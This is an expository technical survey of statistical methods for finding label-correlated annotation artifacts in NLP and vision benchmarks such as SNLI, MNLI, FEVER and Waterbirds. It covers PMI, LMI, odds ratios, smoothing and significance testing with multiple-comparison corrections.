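# Statistical detection of label-correlated features in benchmark datasets

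## What these detectors look for

Researchers train and test many machine-learning systems on labelled datasets, in which each input comes with the answer a system should give. The inputs often contain clues to the answer that have little to do with the intended skill. A well-studied case is SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. Each example in SNLI is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, labelled entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if the premise does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" in the hypothesis are associated with the contradiction label, although a single word in one sentence should reveal very little about how the two sentences are related.

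The explanation probably lies in how people wrote the sentences. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowd workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers contributed to the 570,152 pairs. One worker wrote "The man is sleeping" as the false counterpart to a caption about a man inspecting a uniform. That sentence contradicts nearly any caption in which a man is doing something, so a worker with many captions to get through could easily reuse it. Gururangan and colleagues point out that habits like this do not make any particular example wrong. The skew is in the collection as a whole, so finding it requires statistical methods.

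### Features, labels and artifacts

A feature is any property of the input that a program can compute, such as the presence of a word, the length of an answer or the background of an image. If f is a yes-or-no feature, f(x) = 1 means that the input x has it. The feature is label-correlated if its presence changes the probability of some label y in the dataset, that is, if P(y | f(x) = 1) differs from P(y). SNLI's three labels are nearly equally common, so a word uncorrelated with the label would have about a third of its occurrences under each.

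An artifact is a label-correlated feature that comes from how the dataset was made rather than from the task. Counts alone can't show which of the two a feature comes from. For example, "animal" is typical of entailed hypotheses in SNLI, perhaps because the workers' instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example for a caption about two dogs. But that inference also depends on knowing that a dog is an animal, which is the sort of knowledge the task should test.

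Papers differ on which label-correlated features count as spurious. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines an artifact as a feature that correlates with the label in the dataset but would not in an ideal sample of the true task, which nobody can draw in practice. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), calls a correlation spurious whenever the feature is irrelevant to the intended task, even if the correlation holds in the world. Ducks, for example, tend to sit on water, so a correlation between a watery background and the label "waterbird" would remain in an ideal sample and be spurious only under the survey's definition. If the task were instead to guess the habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one.

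*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses "spurious correlation" for any attribute that shifts a label's probability in the training data, which is simply label correlation. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) assumes that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Unless a particular author's definition is at issue, the safest reading of the term is a correlation that nobody should expect to hold outside the dataset.

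### Correlation in the data and reliance by a model

Whether a feature predicts the label in the data and whether a trained model uses it are separate questions. They are easy to mix up, and doing so seems to cause a good deal of the confusion in this literature.

Ravuru and Srivastava report that in MNLI, which covers a wider range of topics than SNLI, the word "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86. An odds ratio is the odds of a label when a feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent. Suppose that 100 of 300 sentence pairs are contradictions, and that "never" occurs in 20 of those and in 10 of the other 200. The odds of contradiction are 20 to 10, or 2, among pairs with the word and 80 to 190, or about 0.42, among pairs without it. The odds ratio is therefore 4.75, where 1 would mean no association. The 2.86 figure measures an association in MNLI,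 not whether the language model BERT relies on "never" after training on that dataset.

Reliance is the degree to which a trained model's prediction depends on a feature. One way to measure it is to take an input x that has the feature, edit it into a version x′ that lacks the feature but keeps the same correct label, and compute the change in the probability that the model gives to the suspect label y:

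Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x)

If the average over many such edits is clearly below zero, the feature was pushing the model towards y. Observing that a model predicts contradiction too often for sentences with "never" is weaker evidence, because those sentences may have something else in common. Ravuru and Srivastava use such observations only to choose which features to edit.

The 2024 survey reserves the word "shortcut" for a spurious correlation that a model actually uses. Benchmark builders have reason to worry about any strong artifact, since a future model may pick it up. Someone about to deploy a particular model mostly needs to know whether that model relies on an artifact.

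### Training, testing and the recurring datasets

Most of the founding experiments, from 2018 to 2022, fine-tuned BERT or its 2019 successor RoBERTa, both very small by the standards of 2026. Fine-tuning means taking a network already trained on a large body of general text and training it further on labelled examples. An epoch is one pass through those examples. Three epochs are typical for BERT, while experiments on images may run for hundreds.

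Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With natural logarithms, −log p is about 0.11 when p = 0.9 and about 2.30 when p = 0.1. The loss doesn't depend on how the model arrives at p, so if the word "sleeping" raises p, the loss falls just as it would if the model had compared the two sentences.

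A held-out test may not reveal that a model relies on artifacts. An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the training data, so they contain the same artifacts. An out-of-distribution test, which uses examples from a different source, reveals the reliance only if the correlation between artifacts and labels does not hold there.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs. They were collected in much the same way as SNLI's, but the premises came from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. The training set and the "matched" test set cover five of these genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five. The mismatched set is therefore out-of-distribution in genre, but workers wrote its hypotheses to the same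 kind of instructions, so it may well reflect the same writing habits as the training set.

HANS is a more pointed test. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated its 30,000 sentence pairs from templates so that the hypothesis reuses words from the premise, a feature known as lexical overlap. "The doctor was paid by the actor" shares its content words with "The doctor paid the actor" and does not entail it. The dataset has 10,000 examples for each of three faulty rules:

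- a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words;
- a premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself;
- a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within itself.

In half of the examples the rule gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one.

Waterbirds is a similar dataset for images. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto water and 95% of the landbirds onto land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time on images mixed in these proportions, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land. The researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among groups of test examples that share a label and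 an attribute (here, bird and background). The background-only classifier would score zero. Because the researchers planted the artifact, anyone can check a detector's output against the known answer, though a planted artifact may be cleaner than those that arise by accident.

CivilComments is a dataset of comments on online articles, labeled for toxicity. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released nearly two million comments, 450,000 of them annotated with the identities they mention. A classifier may treat a mention of Muslims, for example, as a sign of toxicity. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, introduced a common version of the dataset with 448,000 comments and eight identities. They score a classifier by its lowest true-positive or true-negative rate across the identity groups,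 which amounts to worst-group accuracy over sixteen overlapping groups.

Toxicity classifiers usually return a score, and the user chooses the cut-off. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises these scores without fixing a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

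WinoGrande tests common sense with fill-in-the-blank sentences and two candidate answers. For example, if Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, who had less time to get ready for school? Changing "less" to "more" changes the answer. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues released about 44,000 such problems in *WinoGrande* (2019), along with a filtered set of 12,282 from which they had tried to remove artifacts. *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that developers have continued to use the benchmark for new large language models, including GPT-4 and Gemma 2.

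The filter relies on logistic regression, a classifier that gives each feature a weight, adds the weights of the features present and converts the sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). For a yes-or-no feature with weight w, e^w is the feature's odds ratio when the other features stay fixed. In each round, Sakaguchi and colleagues trained 64 logistic regressions, each on 10,000 randomly drawn problems, and applied each to the remaining problems. They then discarded up to 500 problems for which at least 75% of the predictions were right, and repeated the procedure until fewer than 500 qualified. The inputs were embeddings, the lists of numbers a RoBERTa model uses to represent text, rather than words.

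This is similar to cross-validation, which splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains a classifier on nine, predicts the labels of the tenth, and repeats until every part has been predicted. In both methods, the classifier has not trained on the examples it predicts, so it cannot have memorised them. A correct prediction therefore suggests a pattern that recurs across the dataset.

### What each kind of detector needs

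The 2024 survey sorts detectors by technique, separating those based on a model's performance from those based on altered inputs, explanations or causal analysis. Sorting them by what each one requires is more useful to someone who has a dataset. Only methods based on counting can be used before any model has been trained.

Counting needs features and labels. One tallies how often each word occurs with each label, turns the tallies into a score or a significance test, and ranks the words. This takes little enough computation to repeat while a dataset is still growing, but it cannot show which features a model uses. Pezeshkpour and colleagues add that counting cannot reveal abstract patterns such as lexical overlap. That seems too strong, since McCoy and colleagues counted lexical overlap in MNLI's training set and found 2,158 examples that support the faulty rule and 261 that contradict it.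 They could do so because they already suspected the rule, whereas counting cannot find features that nobody has listed.

Other detectors need one training run. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) records the probability that a model gives to each example's correct label at successive epochs, then plots the example by the mean and standard deviation of those values. This method doesn't need a list of features, but it outputs a set of examples that someone still has to read to work out what they share. An example may also be easy for the model without containing an artifact.

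A weaker model can also serve as a detector. It may be a small network, a network that stops training early, or a classifier that is given the hypothesis without the premise. The usual assumption is that artifacts are easier to learn than the task, so any example the weak model classifies correctly is suspect. WinoGrande's filter largely fits this description. These methods require some training, though not of the final model, and they give wrong results when the artifact is harder to learn than the task.

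Detectors that work from a trained model's errors come later still. If a model relies on backgrounds, it should make more mistakes on waterbirds on land, and a search for groups with unusually many errors may find them. Errors are more direct evidence of reliance than counts are, but only for the model in question, and wrong labels or hard examples can also produce clusters of errors. Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to examine, so the method generally needs held-out examples on which the artifact misleads. Ravuru and Srivastava object that errors are an opaque proxy for groups, since a cluster of mistakes comes without a description of the group.

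In their own method, a language model receives training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that tests whether an input has the pattern. The researchers run the code over a sample of the data and keep a pattern only if its correlation with a label passes a significance test on one part of the sample and again on another. This search requires an existing language model, but it can be done before a classifier is trained for the task. The next step requires the classifier, because a language model edits the patterns out of the inputs and the researchers measure how much the classifier's predictions change.

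## Scoring words by how often they occur with a label

A scan for label-correlated words has five steps:

1. Split each text into tokens, which may be single words or bigrams (pairs of adjacent words).
2. Count how often each word occurs in texts with each label.
3. Smooth the counts by adding a constant to each, or drop words below a minimum count.
4. Give each combination of word and label a score.
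5. Sort the words under each label by score and read the top of the list.

When an example has two parts, researchers usually score the words in only one of them, such as the hypothesis in SNLI. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets*, note that words in the premises should correlate little with the label, because each premise comes with a roughly equal number of hypotheses for each label.

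### PMI, LMI and the odds ratio

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word w and a label y occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(w, y) = log₂ [p(w, y) / (p(w) p(y))] = log₂ [p(y | w) / p(y)]

Here p(w, y) is the share of all tokens that are the word w in a text with label y, while p(w) and p(y) are the shares for the word and the label separately. A score of 0 means no association. With base-2 logarithms, a score of 1 bit means that the word and the label occur together twice as often as they would by chance. If the labels are balanced, p(y) is the same for every label, so PMI ranks words by p(y | w) alone, as Gardner and colleagues point out. A word that occurs only once therefore gets the highest possible score for the label of the text it appears in.

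Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by the joint probability:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log₂ [p(y | w) / p(y)]

A word's local mutual information (LMI) with a label is the amount that pair adds to the total mutual information between words and labels. A common word modestly skewed toward a label can outrank a rare word strongly skewed toward it.

Another possible score is the odds ratio, computed from counts of tokens instead of whole examples. It is better than PMI at separating words that almost perfectly predict a label. With two balanced labels, a word that appears with one label 95% of the time has a PMI of 0.93 bits and odds of 19, while a word at 99% has a PMI of 0.99 bits and odds of 99. But the odds ratio is also inflated for rare words, as *ThaiTrees* (2026) notes in a comparison of vocabulary across Thai text collections.

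Suppose that a dataset has two balanced labels and one million tokens, half of them under each label. Two of its words score as follows for one of the labels:

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 20 | 10,000 |
| Occurrences with the label | 16 | 5,300 |
| Share with the label | 80% | 53% |
| PMI (bits) | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| LMI (millionths of a bit) | 11 | 446 |
| Odds ratio | 4.0 | 1.13 |

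PMI and the odds ratio rank A first, while LMI ranks B first, with a score about 40 times A's. Both rankings are valid. A is the better clue to the label when it occurs, but guessing the label at every occurrence of A would gain only 6 correct answers over chance, compared with 300 for B.

Some researchers adjust the odds ratio for uncertainty instead. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses a 2008 formula by Monroe and colleagues to find words that distinguish two groups of texts. Let a and b be the word's counts in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ the groups' total tokens, α a small smoothing constant, and α₀ that constant times the size of the vocabulary. The smoothed log-odds ratio is

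δ = ln [(a + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − a − α)] − ln [(b + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − b − α)]

Dividing δ by its standard deviation, which is roughly √(1/a + 1/b) here, gives a z-score. The z-score is about 2.5 for A and 6 for B, so B now ranks above A even though its odds ratio is much smaller.

### Smoothing and cut-offs

The amount of smoothing can matter as much as the choice of score. Adding 1 to every count gives A a PMI of 0.63 bits, still far above B's. Adding 100 turns A's counts of 16 and 4 into 116 and 104, and its PMI drops to 0.077. B's PMI barely changes, at 0.082, so B now ranks first. Adding 100 also lowers the PMI of a word that occurs once from 1 bit to 0.007.

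A minimum count is the simpler remedy, but researchers set it at very different levels. Poliak and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, kept words that occurred at least five times. *AmbiFC* (2021), which describes a fact-checking dataset, kept bigrams that occurred more than 50 times, and Tan and colleagues required more than 200 occurrences. Word A meets only the first threshold. Gardner and colleagues call such cut-offs arbitrary and prefer a significance test on the same counts.

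A cut-off can also remove the words that best predict a label. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) uses log-odds ratios to find words that distinguish AI-rewritten abstracts from human-written ones, and keeps only words that occur at least five times in each collection. This avoids unstable ratios, but in an artifact scan the same rule would discard any word that occurs with only one label, however common it was.

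### Writing habits in SNLI and MNLI

Gururangan and colleagues computed PMI between single words and labels in the SNLI and MNLI training sets, after adding 100 to the counts. They chose such heavy smoothing to bring out the most discriminative words. The top five for each label included these:

| Label | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, least, instrument, outside, animal | some, yes, something, sometimes, various |
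| Neutral | tall, first, sad, favorite | because, popular, many, most |
| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, no, tv, cat | never, no, nothing |

Most of these words are not very common. "Outside" appears in 8.0% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses, but "sleeping" appears in only 3.2% of the contradictions and "nobody" in 0.1%. In MNLI, "no" appears in 7.6% of contradictions and "never" in 5.0%. Still, a simple classifier given only the words and bigrams of the hypothesis labelled 67% of SNLI's test examples correctly, so it must have combined many weak clues.

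The researchers trace the words to shortcuts the workers took in writing. To produce a sentence that must be true, a worker could replace "guitar" with "instrument", or turn an exact number into "at least" some smaller one. A neutral sentence needs a plausible detail that is absent from the caption, such as a person's height or a reason for acting. The workers' instructions included one such example, in which puppies run "to catch a stick". To write a contradiction, a worker could use negation or a stock activity such as sleeping. "Cat" probably ranks high for contradiction because so many of the photos show dogs.

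These explanations are conjectures based on the word lists and the instructions, though other evidence supports them somewhat. Poliak and colleagues separately scanned SNLI and found that three of the top ten contradiction words referred to sleep and four to absence or negation. They also scanned MPE, a dataset in which people judged ready-made pairs instead of writing hypotheses. Its most skewed words were much closer to an even split across labels, and a classifier that saw only the hypotheses did no better than always guessing the most common label. But a hypothesis-only classifier did beat that baseline on SciTail, where people had also judged ready-made pairs, so using ready-made pairs is probably not enough to keep out clues to the label.

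### Give-away phrases in FEVER

Each claim in the fact-checking dataset FEVER comes with evidence that supports it, refutes it or is not enough to decide. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) ranked the bigrams in the claims by LMI, because ranking by p(y | w) favours rare phrases. "Did not" came first for the refuted label, followed by "yet to", "does not", "refused to" and "failed to". In the training set, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims. The researchers attribute the pattern to annotators making false claims by altering existing ones.

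Label balance affects how to read these lists. "To be" also made the top ten, although only half of its occurrences were in refuted claims. That is still a high share, because about a fifth of the training claims are refuted.

Schuster and colleagues then checked whether the phrases predicted the same labels in FEVER's held-out development set. For the top 50 to 100 phrases of the supported and refuted labels, the correlation between p(y | w) in the two sets was between 0.5 and 0.8, and it dropped at around rank 400. A check like this seems a better way to decide where to cut off a list than picking a round number. It also exposes accidents of sampling, such as "will ferrell" and "tim rice", which were in the top ten for "not enough info" but never occur in the development claims.

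The researchers estimate that the top 1,000 phrases could be used to guess the verdict for 34.3% of refuted claims in the development set. Later dataset builders used similar scans to check their own datasets. *FEVEROUS* (2021), which introduced a fact-checking dataset with evidence from both text and tables, reports normalised PMI. This version usually divides PMI by −log p(w, y) so that the maximum is 1. The scan found no strong link between claim words and verdicts, but it found a weak one (0.14) between the supported verdict and evidence that was the first element on its page.

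### A bigram scan from 2025

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, argues that LMI gives too much weight to common phrases. His alternative, log-frequency LMI, uses the logarithm of the joint count:

LF-LMI(w, y) = ln count(w, y) × ln [p(y | w) / p(y)]

For contradictions in SNLI, standard LMI ranks "in the" first, although 42% of its 33,127 occurrences are in contradictions. The new score ranks "nobody is" first, and nearly all of its 1,784 occurrences are in contradictions. Every bigram in the new score's top fifteen occurs in contradictions at least 83% of the time, while five of standard LMI's top fifteen do so less than half the time.

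Román Jaimes treats "in the" as noise, which is debatable. The phrase occurs about 13,900 times in contradictions, compared with about 11,000 expected if it had no association with the label. That excess is larger than the total number of times "nobody is" occurs. The new list is easier to read and better for finding phrases that almost always occur with one label, but it leaves out phrases that are weakly associated with a label and occur in far more examples.

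The logarithm doesn't remove the need for a cut-off either. In the two-word example, LF-LMI puts A back above B, 1.30 to 0.50. But a word that occurred only twice, both times with the label, would score 0.48, almost as high as B, which occurred 10,000 times.

Román Jaimes used the list to choose examples for retraining ELECTRA-Small, a language model from 2020. He took 14,631 training examples that contained bigrams from the top 20 and had GPT-5 mini edit each premise to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis the same. After retraining, the model labelled both versions correctly in 81.0% of 468 held-out pairs made in the same way, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. He did not compare these examples with ones chosen by standard LMI or at random, so it is hard to tell how much the new score contributed.

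### Tokenisation and interchangeable words

Two scans of the same dataset can disagree because they split the text differently. Gururangan and colleagues found "nobody" in 0.1% of SNLI's contradictions, but Román Jaimes's count for "nobody is" amounts to about 1% of them, even though a phrase cannot be more common than a word it contains. The most likely explanation is letter case, since a hypothesis beginning with "Nobody" would not count towards "nobody" unless the program first converted the text to lower case. Poliak and colleagues' lists for MPE have the same problem, with separate entries for "Children" and "children".

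Dropping short words has a similar effect. Schuster and colleagues' list for FEVER includes "incapable being", which suggests that they removed "of". *FaVIQ* (2021) also ranked FEVER's bigrams by LMI and reported "is only", "only a" and "incapable of" as the top three for refuted claims. Both lists point to negative wording, but deleting or rebalancing the exact phrases on one list would miss many on the other.

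The choice of unit can also distort scores. Variationist, an open-source tool for such scans, estimates p(y) in its published code by dividing the number of texts with a label by the total number of tokens. This raises the PMI of every word under that label by the logarithm of the average text length, which is 3 bits for texts that average eight words. The order of words by plain PMI within a label stays the same, but the tool's weighted version multiplies PMI by the word's count, so the extra 3 bits push common words up the list whether or not they are associated with the label.

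When workers express the same idea with interchangeable words, its count is split among them. In Poliak and colleagues' scan, "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps" occur 108, 43 and 20 times, each with the contradiction label about nine times in ten. A worker's habit of writing that people are asleep is therefore more common than any single word's count indicates, and rarer variants may fall below the cut-off. *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) groups phrases into equivalence classes and computes PMI for each class. The result then depends on how well the classes fit the habit.

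### Clues that no single word carries

Gururangan and colleagues found several clues to the label in SNLI that their word list could not show. Neutral hypotheses have a median length of nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Among entailed hypotheses, 8.8% use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Ravuru and Srivastava's language model can propose such features, and the two researchers compared its results on CivilComments with those from PMI.

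Grammar can also be a clue to the label. In the FN+ dataset, a program replaced words in sentences with supposed paraphrases, sometimes producing results like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues found few common words in FN+ that gave away the label, yet a classifier that saw only the hypotheses still beat the majority baseline. Of 50 sentences they read that the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 it had correctly labelled as not entailed. Single-word counts also ignore word order, and bigrams capture only a little of it.

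A clue that depends on both sentences is the hardest to detect. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built one by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. When the premise has code word A, the label is entailment if the hypothesis has B, neutral if it has D and contradiction if it has F. Other combinations follow the same pattern, so each code word occurs equally often with all three labels and has a PMI of zero, even though the pair always determines the label.

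Something similar happens in the original SNLI, where a BERT classifier given only the hypothesis reached 70.1% accuracy. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, equivalent to correcting 15% of the classifier's earlier errors. A single noun such as "camera" should rarely be enough to judge whether a boy is crying, but combined with the hypothesis it helped the classifier guess the label.

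## Testing words for significance: the competency-problems framework

PMI, LMI and the odds ratio rank words, but a researcher still has to decide how rare a word may be and how far down the list to read. Gardner and colleagues proposed a significance test to settle both questions. Their null hypothesis, which describes the counts expected in a dataset without artifacts, is the strict assumption that every word is equally likely to appear with each label.

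### The competency assumption

A competency problem is a task in which, by assumption, no single feature on its own carries information about the label. If x_i means that the input has feature i, and there are K labels, the condition is

p(y | x_i) = 1/K

for every feature and every label. The value is 0.5 with two labels and one third in SNLI. All the information about the label must then lie in combinations of features. "Not" and "good" could each be useless as clues to whether a review is favourable, for example, while "not good" is a strong one.

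The paper's main example is a film review that contains the word "amazing". In a random sample of real reviews, the word would probably appear mostly in positive ones, and Gardner and colleagues don't deny this. They argue that the correlation reflects how often reviewers happen to use the word in one way or another, rather than knowledge of what sentences mean. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and would not judge a review by that word alone. Someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately should use the correlation, but a test of whether a machine understands language should exclude it, because it lets the machine label reviews without understanding them.

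### A model of biased collection

To work out how artifacts arise, Gardner and colleagues imagine an annotator who starts from a perfect source and picks from it unevenly. With two labels, the procedure is:

1. The annotator draws an example from a distribution that meets the competency assumption.
2. If the example has feature x_i and the disfavoured label, the annotator rejects it with probability r and draws again.
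3. The annotator keeps any other example.

Half of the draws with the feature have the favoured label, and the annotator keeps all of them. The other half have the disfavoured label, and the annotator keeps a fraction 1 − r. The favoured label's share among the kept examples with the feature is therefore

p(y | x_i) = (1/2) / [1/2 + (1 − r)/2] = 1 / (2 − r)

This share is 0.5 when r = 0, two thirds when r = 0.5 and 1 when r = 1. It does not depend on how common the feature is or how many examples the annotator collects. In the earlier example, word A had 80% of its 20 occurrences under one label, which corresponds to a rejection rate of 0.75. Word B had 53% of its 10,000 occurrences under one label, which corresponds to a rate of about 0.11.

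The model treats annotators as accepting or rejecting sentences, although SNLI's workers wrote their own. But a worker who thinks of "nobody" only when asked for a false caption produces the same counts as one who rejects nearly every other use of the word. The model also suggests that hiring more annotators would help if their habits differ, because the skews tend to cancel out. Skews that come from shared instructions or common usage would remain however many people took part.

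### Why more data does not remove the bias

Suppose that the dataset contains n independent occurrences of the word, each with probability p of having the favoured label. The observed share p̂ then has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. Since p = 1/(2 − r) and 1 − p = (1 − r)/(2 − r),

Var(p̂) = (1 − r) / [(2 − r)² n]

The paper's variance formula squares the factor (1 − r)/(2 − r)², apparently by mistake. At r = 0 the formula gives a variance of 1/(16n), but the test that follows uses the correct value, 1/(4n). The error does not affect the argument, because both variances are proportional to 1/n.

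As n grows, p̂ settles ever closer to 1/(2 − r), which is above 0.5 for any r above zero. The test measures how far p̂ lies from the unbiased share p₀, in units of the standard deviation that p̂ would have if there were no bias:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

The test is one-sided because rejections in this model can only raise the favoured label's share. With two labels, the expected z-score after n occurrences of a word is r√n/(2 − r). An annotator with r = 0.1 produces a share of 52.6% regardless of dataset size, but the expected z-score rises from about 0.5 after 100 occurrences to 5.3 after 10,000 and 53 after a million. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not reduce it.

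Gardner and colleagues found far fewer significant words in a random 24% sample of SNLI's training data than in the full set. They drew the sample as a baseline for a scan of "ambiguous" examples. It came from the same workers and should contain the same writing habits, so a short list of significant words from a small dataset is weak evidence that the dataset is clean.

### Setting the threshold

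Word A has a z-score of 2.7 and word B has a z-score of 6.0, close to the values from the smoothed log-odds ratio. If A were the only word tested, 2.7 would be fairly strong evidence, since an unbiased word would score that high about four times in a thousand. But a scan tests every word in the vocabulary. With 28,000 words and a significance level of 0.01, about 280 would pass by chance even if none were correlated with the label. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026), which looks for words that are more common in research articles that a language model scores highly, calls false positives almost certain for this reason.

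Gardner and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For SNLI's vocabulary of about 28,000 words, a level of 0.01 becomes 0.01/28,000, or about 3.6 in ten million, and a word needs a z-score of about 4.96 to pass. The test therefore flags B but not A. Testing each word against all three labels would require 84,000 tests but raise the threshold only to about 5.2.

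With two labels, the share that a word needs in order to pass is 1/2 + 4.96/(2√n):

| Occurrences of the word | Share with one label needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 20 | over 100%, so impossible |
| 100 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 52.5% |
| 100,000 | 50.8% |

A word needs at least 25 occurrences to pass the test, even if all of them have the same label, so word A could not have passed however skewed its labels were. The formula relies on a normal approximation that is rough for rare words. An exact binomial calculation lowers the minimum to 22 and puts the probability of A's counts at about 0.006 instead of 0.004.

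### Any false alarm, or the share of false alarms

The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of even one false alarm in the whole scan. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. If a scan flags 1,000 words and 50 of them have no real correlation with the label, 5% of its discoveries are false. Many researchers would accept that, although the family-wise standard counts even one false alarm as a failure.

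Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th one with i × q/m, where q is the tolerated share of false alarms. It finds the largest i whose p-value is within this limit, then flags that result and all those before it. Their example is a trial of heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons, in which the fourth-smallest p-value, for deaths in hospital, was 0.0095. At a level of 0.05, Bonferroni's limit is 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and only three results pass. Under the new procedure, the limit for the fourth result is 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.0133, so it passes too.

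Whether this procedure flags a word depends on the other words in the dataset. With q = 0.05 and 28,000 words, it would flag A if about 2,000 other words had p-values at least as small. It could therefore flag A in a heavily skewed dataset but not in a cleaner one, even if A's counts were the same in both.

Benjamini and Hochberg recommend their approach for screening, where researchers want as many candidates as possible but too many false leads would burden the follow-up work. Most artifact scans are like this. However, their proof assumes independent tests, and words that tend to appear in the same sentences have related counts. Bonferroni suits a researcher who will act on each flagged word without checking it further.

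*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), an audit of bias in language models, applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 0.05 to the words in each comparison. It does not correct across its nine subject domains or across models, and it treats patterns that span domains as descriptive only.

Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025), in *ToMATO*, tested the words in the answer options of four benchmarks about characters' thoughts and feelings. They flagged any word with a z-score of at least 1.96 in either direction and reported no correction for the number of words tested. They flagged from 1.16% of the vocabulary in ToMATO, their own benchmark, to 6.04% in ToMBench. Chance alone would flag about 5% of common words, so these figures are little evidence of artifacts in any of the four benchmarks.

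The shares below 5% may partly reflect rare words, because a word that occurs only once cannot reach a z-score of 1.96 when one option in four is correct. ToMATO may well be cleaner than the other datasets, since its wrong answers are real thoughts from other moments in the same conversation, but the percentages also depend on the size of each dataset and its vocabulary.

### The scan of SNLI

For SNLI, Gardner and colleagues set p₀ to one third, removed punctuation and split the text at spaces. They report a very large number of significant words, many more than a PMI ranking would suggest, but give no total. Their plot includes words from earlier scans, such as "sleeping", "nobody" and "outdoors". It also marks "vacation" and "competition" for the neutral label and "person" and "people" for entailment. These fit the earlier explanations because a vacation is a plausible detail that a caption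 would rarely confirm, and "person" is a safe replacement for "man".

The words with the highest z-scores are much plainer. "For" and "to" are the top two for neutral, while "there" ranks first and "near" fifth for entailment. PMI would rank these words low because they are only slightly skewed toward one label, but they occur so often that the skew is very unlikely to be due to chance. The workers' instructions may have contributed, since the neutral sample caption quoted earlier contains "to" and the true one contains "there".

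The word "nobody" is at the other extreme. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) found it in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples in SNLI's training set. That is about 1.3% of the contradictions, far more than Gururangan and colleagues counted. Serrano and colleagues converted the text to lower case for their word scan, which supports the explanation that the counts differ because of letter case.

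### Verbs and prepositions

Gardner and colleagues also scanned a dataset labeled for prepositional-phrase attachment, the classic parsing problem of deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb or the noun. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" belongs to the verb because it describes the eating, whereas in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to the noun.

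The researchers took their examples from the English Web Treebank, a collection of web text with the grammar marked by hand. They kept cases in which a verb is followed by a non-subject noun phrase that depends on it, and then by a prepositional phrase that attaches to either the verb or the noun phrase. The feature was the pair of verb and preposition, and the label was which of the two the prepositional phrase attached to. The pair "go" and "for", for example, occurs with both labels. In "going to be a great year for Fujairah", the phrase "for Fujairah" attaches to "year", while in "went to the Willow Lounge this past weekend for dinner", "for dinner" attaches to "went".

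Gardner and colleagues plot the pairs that occur at least ten times, with a threshold at z = 1.96 that is not corrected for the number of pairs. Many of the pairs that also occur in a separate test set of slightly edited sentences, such as "use" with "for", lie above or near the threshold. The researchers suggest that reliance on these pairs could explain why parsers had done poorly on the edited sentences. The evidence for this is weak because the threshold is lenient and the counts are small.

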